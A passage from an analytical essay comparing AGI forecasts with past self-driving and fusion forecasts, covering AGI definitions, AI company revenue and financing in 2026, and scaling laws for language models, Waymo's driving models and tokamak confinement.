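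The comparison group has also changed. The 2023 levels compare an AI only with people who have the relevant skill, so at translation it would have to match the median translator. The newer scheme uses a broad sample of adults, most of whom can't translate at all. This difference matters less because the newer tests cover basic faculties rather than professions, but the same percentile still means different things in the two schemes.

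### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures progress toward AGI as a single percentage. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and adapts the tests psychologists use for each. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

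OpenAI released the two models about two and a half years apart. If scores kept rising at the same pace, a system would reach 100 around the start of 2029.

The individual scores make the 2029 date look much less reliable. Seven of the ten abilities account for the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, rising from 20 points to 50 out of a possible 70. The other three (storing new long-term memories, retrieving old ones, and speed) together scored 7 out of 30 for both models. These three therefore account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 was missing. The 2029 date depends on them starting to improve just as the others approach their maximum scores. They might, and later models may already have gained some of those points, but the GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals give no reason to expect it.

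Storage is the most serious gap, because both models scored zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting lets high scores elsewhere offset the zero, and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also point out that people work around the weakness by giving the AI a long record of earlier work to read each time. This makes the AI look more general than it is, which they think can mislead people about when AGI will come.

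### A question with a yes-or-no answer

Forecasting sites need a target that someone can declare met. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can do four things. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the question and its criteria. The system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and ask difficult questions to find out whether it is human;
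- control a robot well enough to put together a complicated model car from instructions;
- score highly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects;
- score highly on APPS, a set of programming problems.

Passing only three of the four tests does not count, and neither does combining a chatbot that passes three with a separate robot that passes the fourth.

In August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI was July 2032. By July 2026 it had moved to November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for an easier target, "weakly general" AI, was September 2027, about three years earlier, although both targets have "general AI" in their names.

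The criteria allow the question to be settled, but they don't quite capture AGI. Sarma and colleagues think that the need for checkable criteria narrows the target and so probably makes these forecasts earlier than survey forecasts. According to an article summarised on Longterm Wiki, a system could pass every test and still be too poor at working alone to replace employees. Conversely, a system that could do every office job but not build the model car would fail, even though most people would consider it an AGI.

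### One system, several verdicts

These definitions led to very different conclusions about whether GPT-4 was AGI, and the differences didn't depend on any disagreement about what it could do. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could discuss a huge range of topics, work in many languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough without reliability, and put such models at the bottom of their scale. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27 out of 100. The Metaculus question stayed open.

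In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly tested the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim passed when AGI meant doing better than people at a chosen set of tasks. It failed when AGI meant reaching DeepMind's Competent level, matching people across a full set of psychological tests, or learning unfamiliar skills efficiently. Definitions based on replacing workers couldn't be applied without evidence about jobs. One person did all the scoring, and the sources date from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might do better. The finding that the definitions disagree is still convincing, because they measure different things.

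AI is useful before it reaches AGI, which sets it apart from fusion and, to a lesser extent, from self-driving. But this doesn't make it easier to predict when AGI will arrive, because forecasters still have to predict when AI will cross a threshold. Graded scores show that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4, but people have to choose which score counts as AGI, and the last few abilities needed to reach it may take the longest.

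Recent forecasts show how much those choices can differ. Jason Lee's blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026, Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") looks at the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction for the next 12 months is "AGI 2027", with no definition. A panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Without a definition in the report, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap is real disagreement.

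Predictions about self-driving had the same ambiguity. "Self-driving cars by the end of 2020" came true for people in part of Phoenix if it meant level 4, but no car has reached level 5 yet.

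## Does early revenue make AI progress more dependable?

Because people will pay for AI that falls well short of AGI, its builders can use the sales to fund better models. The process runs in a loop:

1. A company sells access to a model.
2. The revenue pays for more computing power (compute) and staff, and encourages investors to pay for more still.
3. The company uses these to build a better model.
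4. The better model brings in more money, and the company starts again.

An AI company that earns revenue early doesn't need backers who will wait decades for a return. If that revenue keeps funding better AI, which then brings in more revenue, AI is less likely than fusion to stall for lack of money.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and they fit the loop fairly well. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the same six months it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), or about 60 cents for every dollar of revenue.

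The last step, in which a better model sells more, is harder to check. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some of that revenue must come from existing customers switching to the newest version, which brings in no new money. The figure also means that a model earns most of its money within months, so the company has to keep building new ones just to keep its customers.

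OpenAI's recent trouble is better evidence, because a new model failed to bring in more revenue. In late 2026, the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below its target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that partly blamed the poor reception of the company's latest model. Customers do seem to respond to the quality of a new model, whether it is good or bad.

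The $50 billion is a run rate, meaning revenue over a short period scaled up to a full year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by November. The two companies' combined run rate was therefore about $131 billion, up from the $100 billion that Todd gave for July, though the companies may calculate their run rates differently.

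The companies differ in how much they depend on investors. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of $34.5 billion, so customers covered nearly all of its costs (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). It had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026).

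Neither company owns most of the data centres it uses. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres and chips. Much of that money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. AI customers are paying for a large part of the research at one laboratory, but not yet for the whole build-up of compute.

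### What cars and reactors cost before they earn

Fusion companies have investors but no electricity to sell. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building SPARC, raised another $1 billion in July 2026 (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Google has agreed to buy power from the company's first planned power station, but the company can't deliver any until the station works. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, counted a total of about $9.8 billion raised by fusion companies worldwide by July 2025, about as much as Anthropic spent on research computing in half a year.

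A robotaxi company can start earning much sooner, but in each city it first has to spend a lot on cars, depots, tests on local streets, and staff to clean, charge and repair the fleet. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 to pay for its expansion. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports Waymo's losses together with those of several smaller ventures. Together they lost $4.4 billion in 2024, and Waymo probably accounted for much of that.

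Dwarkesh Patel told Karpathy on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car, and that the company can spread the cost of training over all the copies. Karpathy agreed for digital work, saying "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." But he expected knowledge work at scale to need a huge amount of compute, and he thought law, insurance and public hostility could hinder AI as they had hindered self-driving cars. He added that Waymo had put its cars on the road before they made economic sense.

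Anthropic's accounts support Patel. Kahn reports that the company's cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, to $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while its revenue grew more than thirteenfold. On those figures, serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from about 85 cents a year earlier.

Waymo's costs are harder to spread. Its California rides dipped in the third quarter of 2026, but its cars drove 18% more miles there than in the second quarter, and 47.9% of the third-quarter miles had no passenger aboard. Hubbard suggests, among other explanations, that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, and points out that empty cars need remote help too. Waymo has no other use for a robotaxi without a passenger, whereas an AI company with too many copies of a model can switch some off and use the chips for research.

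Copies are cheap only if the company already has the chips, though. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic needed more compute than it had reserved and spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that this cost "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts.

Cheap copies would help AGI spread quickly once someone has built it, which is a good reason not to expect a slow city-by-city expansion like Waymo's. But they bring the first AGI closer only by making the company developing it richer.

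### Driving had paying customers too

Early revenue distinguishes AI from fusion, because fusion companies had no comparable revenue when they made their forecasts. It distinguishes AI much less sharply from self-driving cars, because carmakers were selling driver assistance well before anyone ran a driverless taxi. Tesla began selling a package called "Full Self-Driving" in October 2016, and by 2022 the package cost up to $15,000 in the United States, though drivers still had to watch the road.

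In 2016, someone could have described a loop for Tesla in which customers buy the self-driving package, their money and driving data improve the software, and the better software sells more cars. Tesla did improve the software and make the sales, but Musk's dates for self-driving were still badly wrong.

Revenue gives a company a reason to work on what customers will buy now, which may differ from the product being forecast. A carmaker can earn more from driver assistance by making the software smoother or adding it to cheaper models, but neither brings it much closer to a driverless car.

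Some AI revenue has the same weakness. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", but a chatbot can show more adverts without becoming more capable. If advertising became the main source of income, the company would have a reason to work on holding people's attention instead of on AGI.

Most of Anthropic's revenue seems more likely to encourage progress toward AGI. About 80% of it in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, often to write software. These customers can spend less next month if the models don't do the work, whereas Tesla's buyers paid in advance for abilities the company had only promised, so it had their money whether or not it delivered on time. Anthropic's business customers also have an obvious reason to want AI that can do longer jobs with less supervision, which is part of what AGI means, and the same coding tools help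 AI companies with their own research.

Forecasters still can't tell from early revenue how much improvement remains. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, revenue can fund a larger search for it but doesn't indicate when the search will succeed.

### When the backers gave up

Two of Waymo's main rivals did lose their funding. Argo AI, backed mainly by Ford and Volkswagen, began running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin in May 2022. It closed that October after failing to attract new investors, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and Ford moved its spending to driver assistance.

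General Motors did much the same with Cruise, its robotaxi company. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, it stopped funding the robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. California had suspended Cruise's permits about a year earlier. Some of Cruise's engineers went to work on Super Cruise, the driver assistance system that General Motors was already selling.

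Both carmakers could give up on robotaxis and keep a partial product that customers liked. Early revenue had made their businesses safer but also made the final goal easier to abandon. An AI company's shareholders might likewise prefer to stick with good-enough coding assistants if those were profitable and each attempt at something better lost money. Competition makes this less likely for now, because a company whose revenue comes mostly from its newest models would soon lose customers if it stopped improving them.

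The self-driving field lost two of its leading companies, Argo and Cruise, which may have slowed it but didn't stop it. Waymo kept going because Alphabet could afford to fund it, and it reached ten cities. The effect would probably be similar if a single AI laboratory ran short of money. OpenAI's flat sales coincide with gains for its competitors, so customers may be moving their spending within the industry. A shortage that hit every laboratory at once would be far more serious.

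### Spending that grows faster than revenue

A company whose revenue is growing rapidly can still come to depend on investors if its costs grow faster. Anthropic came close to this in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which used no cash. The company still made a profit if such charges and pay in shares are excluded, but its margin on that basis fell from 19% to 15%, which implies that its other costs rose by about 54%.

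A company can easily survive a difference of seven percentage points for one quarter. In a hypothetical example where a larger difference lasts for years, a company earns $50 billion a year, spends all of it and has $100 billion in savings. Its revenue then grows by 40% a year and its spending by 60%.

| Year | Revenue ($bn) | Spending ($bn) | Gap ($bn) | Savings left ($bn) | Needed from outside ($bn) |
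|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 128 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 137 | 205 | 68 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 192 | 328 | 136 | 0 | 136 |

The savings last until late in the third year, when the company needs $8 billion in outside funding. A year later it needs $136 billion, or 41% of its spending, even though its revenue has nearly quadrupled.

If revenue grew by 20% a year instead of 40%, the savings would still run out in the third year, but the company would need about $94 billion that year instead of $8 billion.

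Now suppose that revenue grows by 40% as planned but investors refuse to provide more money. The company can spend only its revenue and remaining savings, which total $197 billion in the third year and $192 billion in the fourth. Its spending, which had been growing by more than half each year, falls slightly. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have seen almost no warning of this in the spending figures. How much this would delay AGI depends on how much the extra compute would have contributed to progress.

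Anthropic's real commitments are larger than anything in the example. It has agreed to pay about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, with $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion is due by September 2027. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year, well above the company's current revenue run rate. Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending.

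That is possible, since the company's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion within 2026. But its customers have promised far less than it has. At the end of June, it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales, and many customers could cut their use with little or no notice. In its prospectus, the company warned that it could not be sure its revenue would "continue to grow at all".

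### The financing risk in late 2026

The cloud companies are now borrowing heavily. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that the largest would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than twice the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

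The Bank also warned that the financing was increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread to another, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) (Chinese for "Bank of England: surge in AI borrowing adds to risks in the financial system"). Anthropic's financing is circular because Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in the company and also sell it computing. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business at about $121.3 billion. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Alphabet could lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

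Investors have already become more nervous. The Bank noted that share prices had fallen sharply because of worries about AI companies, but it still thought prices were high by some measures and depended on profits that AI has yet to make. On 4 December, after the reports about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 12%. Nvidia's shares fell 8% that day, also following a hostile Senate hearing. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, even after reducing both the amount and the valuation it sought.

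The loop seems to have started working in reverse at OpenAI. A disappointing model led to flat sales, which made investors cautious. This will take time to do much damage, because the company has about $130 billion and expects to use up $45 billion this year, a rate at which the money would last almost three years. Anthropic could last even longer, having raised about $81 billion from its share sale in November, when AI shares were already falling.

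Karpathy compared the construction of AI data centres with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies built networks for an internet that arrived a decade later. He didn't think AI companies were necessarily overbuilding, because he expected people to find uses for the compute. If he is wrong and the industry crashes, the data centres will still exist and someone could buy them cheaply. But their chips would not stay useful for a decade, because chips go out of date much faster than cables.

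AI companies have so much cash, and so many data centres already under construction, that a loss of investor confidence in 2027 would probably have little effect on forecasts of AGI by 2028. It would matter far more to forecasts for the early 2030s, because many of them assume that spending keeps growing. By then the companies will need either much higher revenue or investors still willing to cover the shortfall.

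## Are the returns to more compute predictable, and did driving and fusion lack such laws?

AI companies spend so much on compute partly because they can estimate how much a bigger training run will improve a model. They use scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data or compute, fitted to past training runs. If the builders of self-driving cars and fusion reactors had no such formulas, their missed dates would be a poorer guide to AI.

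Fusion researchers did have a scaling law. Driving software seems to follow a similar one, but nobody had shown this when Musk and Christiano made their forecasts.

### What a scaling law predicts

The laws usually predict a number called loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have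 a loss of 0.69, so lower is better.

The best-known version of the law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the amount of training data, in tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain however large the model and however much data it had, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
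- A and B set how much loss comes from having too small a model and too little data.
- α and β set how quickly those two losses shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data then has a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data require a hundred times the compute:

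| Parameters | Tokens of data | Relative compute | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can still remove. The returns are regular, but they shrink.

Researchers have no firm theory of why this works, but an earlier version of the law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, held while compute grew by a factor of ten million. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company's researchers used the method to predict the finished model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

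The value of E, the floor on loss, is less certain. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data in 2024 and estimated E at about 1.82, which is higher than the total loss the original constants give for the 700-billion-parameter model. Epoch's constants give that model a loss of about 1.89. So two reasonable fits to the same experiments disagree about a model only ten times larger than the 70-billion-parameter one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, counts the unknown floor among four problems with using loss to set limits on AI development.

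### From loss to ability

Scaling laws predict only how much additional compute will reduce a model's loss. To get from there to a date for AGI, a forecaster also has to predict what a model with that loss will be able to do and when somebody will train one capable enough to count as AGI.

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that the pace of progress in predicting text is key to understanding advances in AI. Two weeks later, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces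 whatever earns a reward.

The gap between loss and ability can be large. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) (Chinese for "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, revealing three generations of very strong internal models") lists losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
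|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so losses can only be meaningfully compared within one company. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss but scores 22 points apart. That is a large gap, given that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by less than five points. Based on loss alone, one would also have expected GPT-4.5 to be better than o3, but it was clearly worse.

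These cases were not unusual. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. This suggests that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, in work that the formula leaves out. The data may exaggerate this, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and tested the models on a small sample of text, but the ability scores support the same conclusion.

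Loss is still informative, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well it tracks the performance people notice in practice, even though it measures prediction and not success at tasks. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a set of programming problems before it had finished training the model. That prediction covered one kind of task, for which researchers already had scores from smaller models. They have no scores to extrapolate from for abilities that no smaller model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

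### From loss to date

OpenAI's figures also show how badly a forecaster can go wrong by extrapolating the trend in loss over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the older line from February to November would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the newer line gives about 0.12.

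The scaling law may have held despite this. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against compute, which the law uses to predict loss. A plausible explanation, from LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, the law could have held throughout, but it couldn't have been used to predict when OpenAI's engineers would get large training runs working again.

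According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a faster fall in loss has not so far brought an equally fast rise in the models' measured abilities, and researchers disagree about why.

### Waymo's scaling law for driving

Driving software follows a similar formula. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo researchers gave models five seconds of movements by nearby cars, pedestrians and cyclists, along with a map and the state of the traffic lights. The models then had to predict how eight of these road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers divided each movement into small steps from a fixed list, so that a model could predict the next step as a language model predicts the next token.

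The data covered about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, all with a person at the wheel. The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. For each of seven compute budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss.

As compute grew, the lowest loss fell along a power law, as it does for language models. The best way to use more compute was to grow the model about one and a half times as fast as the data. With the fitted exponents, ten times the compute calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples.

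At any given compute budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language and more spatial reasoning. They also note that most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model may need a lot of data to learn the rare situations.

Earlier researchers had often found that improvement in predicting traffic did not carry over to driving. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore gave their models a route to follow and let them drive in a simulator for 30 seconds. A model failed if it caused a collision or travelled significantly more or less far than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell roughly as a power law as training compute grew. This is the study's most important result for forecasting, but the failure count doesn't measure safety, because an overcautious car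 counts as a failure just as a crash does.

Both curves also seemed to flatten towards a floor. A power law with an added constant, like the E in the language formula, fitted the losses much better than a pure power law. The researchers think the floor is more likely to have come from their limited data, the overlap between training examples, and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models than from the inherent uncertainty about what a pedestrian will do next, which no amount of data or compute would remove. If they are right, better data would lower the floor.

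Baniodeh and colleagues say that their range of compute was too narrow to show that driving performance follows a power law, rather than merely improving as compute grows. Waymo is less careful in its own summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*. It says developers can begin to "know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance, and it extends the result to real-world driving, though the tests were in simulation.

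Other results are mixed. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which used a public Waymo dataset, found that the scaling laws hold to some extent. In their review of earlier work, Baniodeh and colleagues describe one group that found a power law in 30,000 hours of driving, with large gains from adding more examples of rare situations. Another group found that its largest models had begun to memorise their training data, and warned against scaling beyond a certain point.

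The existence of a scaling law therefore doesn't distinguish AI from self-driving today. Waymo had evidence of one in 2025, but its cars still drove into roadworks and floods in 2026. Average performance over millions of ordinary miles can improve steadily while a few rare situations remain unsolved, and the scaling law doesn't predict which ones.

### What forecasters had in 2016

Nobody had such a formula for driving when Christiano made his first bet, so self-driving forecasters lacked something that AI forecasters now have. Baniodeh and colleagues trace the study of these laws in deep learning to a 2017 paper on translation, language, images and speech.

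Driving had trends in performance rather than scaling laws. In 2004, in the US government's first desert race for driverless vehicles, no entrant got as far as eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a course of more than 130 miles. In the main annual contest for image recognition, the winner's error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. Disengagements (when the automation switched off or the driver took over) in Google's test cars in California fell from about 0.8 per thousand miles in 2015 to about 0.2 in 2016.

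These trends were real and steep, but they tracked performance over time, so nobody could calculate how much more data or compute would make a car safe without a driver. Many AI forecasts also extend a trend through time, such as the length of task that AI can complete. In that respect, they are more like the driving forecasts of 2016 than like a scaling law.

Even with Waymo's formula, Christiano would have had trouble predicting when driverless cars would reach a tenth city. He would have needed to know how far simulated failures had to fall before companies could remove the human driver, and how quickly companies would collect the data.

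### A model that has to fit in a car

A language model can run on a rack of computers in a data centre and take minutes to answer a hard question. Driving software has to run in the car, because it must keep working when the mobile connection fails. It also has to respond almost at once, because a car travelling at 60 miles an hour covers 27 metres in a second.

Suppose a car's computer can read 250 gigabytes of memory a second and stores each parameter in one byte. It has to read nearly every parameter once for each step of a plan, and an 11-second plan in Waymo's study has 22 steps. The study's largest model, with 118 million parameters, could produce that plan in about a hundredth of a second. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about six seconds, and the car would travel 165 metres in that time.

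Power also limits a self-driving car's computer. An electric car that averages 15 miles an hour in town and uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile draws about 4.5 kilowatts. A one-kilowatt computer would raise that draw by more than a fifth, and the car would have to get rid of the heat. A data-centre server with eight AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than twice as much as the whole car.

A company that sells cars before its self-driving software is ready also has to guess how much computing power the finished software will need. In 2016 Tesla said its new cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many later cars whose owners had bought the self-driving package.

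It is hard to say how much these limits delayed driverless cars. Waymo's results suggest that they matter less than one might expect, at least for predicting traffic and planning a path, because the best models for that task are small anyway. Baniodeh and colleagues note that small models respond quickly, so improvements from more training can be used directly in the car. They also found that a small model could, up to a point, rival a larger one by generating many possible futures and grouping them. The limits would be much more restrictive for a single large model that also interpreted the camera images and reasoned about an unfamiliar scene, such as police waving traffic around a closure.

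AI that runs in data centres avoids most of this, which is an advantage over driving. Its builders can make a model larger or run it for longer, and see whether that helps before they worry about cost. An AGI that only a large data centre could run would still meet a capability milestone, whereas a driving system that needed a data centre in the car would be of little use.

### Fusion's scaling law

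Tokamak designers have had a formula like this for decades. It predicts the energy confinement time, which is roughly how long the hot fuel, or plasma, holds its heat. The version that ITER's physicists published in 1999, fitted to measurements from many tokamaks, is:

τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × P^−0.69 × R^1.97 × ε^0.58 × κ^0.78 × M^0.19

Here τ is the confinement time in seconds, and the letters have different meanings from those in the AI formula:

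- I is the electric current in the plasma, in millions of amperes.
- B is the strength of the magnetic field, in teslas.
- n is the plasma's density, in units of 10^19 particles per cubic metre.
- P is the heating power, in megawatts.
- R is the radius of the doughnut, in metres, from its centre to the middle of the tube.
- ε is the radius of the tube divided by R.
- κ is the height of the tube's cross-section divided by its width.
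- M is the average mass of the fuel's nuclei, where ordinary hydrogen is about 1.

Size has the largest exponent. If R doubles with everything else fixed, the plasma holds its heat almost four times as long. Doubling the heating power P cuts the confinement time by 38%. For ITER's planned dimensions, the formula gives about 3.6 seconds.

Physicists learned early that such formulas can fail outside the range of their data. In the 1970s they fitted the formulas to plasmas that got most of their heat from their own electric current. When they added strong heating from outside, around 1980, the plasmas lost heat much faster than the formulas implied. In 1982 a German team came across a state called H-mode, in which a plasma holds its heat about twice as long. The 1999 formula describes that state. The US Congress set its goal of a demonstration plant by 2000 before physicists knew about H-mode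 or had a reliable formula for strongly heated plasmas.

The exponents are not settled. In 2021 Geert Verdoolaege and colleagues fitted a new formula with more recent data and found that confinement rose only slightly faster than R, rather than nearly as R squared. Some of the other exponents changed too, so their prediction for ITER was only somewhat lower.

Progress towards fusion breakeven is usually measured by the triple product, which is the plasma's density times its temperature times its confinement time. From the late 1960s to 1996, the best triple product achieved in a tokamak rose about ten thousandfold, doubling roughly every two years. The Japanese tokamak JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10^21 kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre in 1996. A plasma that keeps itself hot needs at least about 3 × 10^21, so the trend implied that a tokamak would reach that level by about 1998.

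No tokamak has beaten the 1996 record. (The laser experiments that passed breakeven use a different method.) The formula still worked, but it implied that designers should build a much larger machine or one with a much stronger field, and for nearly 30 years nobody finished such a machine.

ITER is the larger machine, with about twice the radius of the Joint European Torus, and its managers don't expect to run it on high-gain fuel until 2039. SPARC uses a stronger magnetic field instead. Field strength has only a small exponent in the confinement formula, but a stronger field lets operators drive a larger current before the plasma becomes unstable. Doubling both the field and the current roughly doubles the confinement time. Commonwealth Fusion Systems could choose this route because better superconductors had become available, which the confinement formula could not be used to predict.

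### How long the inputs can keep growing

Fusion shows that a law relating inputs to results gives no date unless the forecaster also knows how fast the inputs will grow. The same is true of AI. In the example with 70 billion parameters, halving the removable loss took a hundred times the compute. The wait for that depends entirely on the growth rate:

| Growth in compute each year | Years to a hundredfold increase | Years if methods also improve threefold a year |
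|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 times | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 times | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| None | Never | 4.2 |

The last column assumes that each year researchers find ways to get the same result with a third of the compute needed the year before. The factor of three is only an illustration.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in leading training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also estimated that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip supply as the tightest limits. Growth that fast can't continue for very long, because each year's increase requires more new power stations, chip factories and money than the last. Customers and investors may not pay for it, and a company willing to build may still have to wait years for a grid connection.

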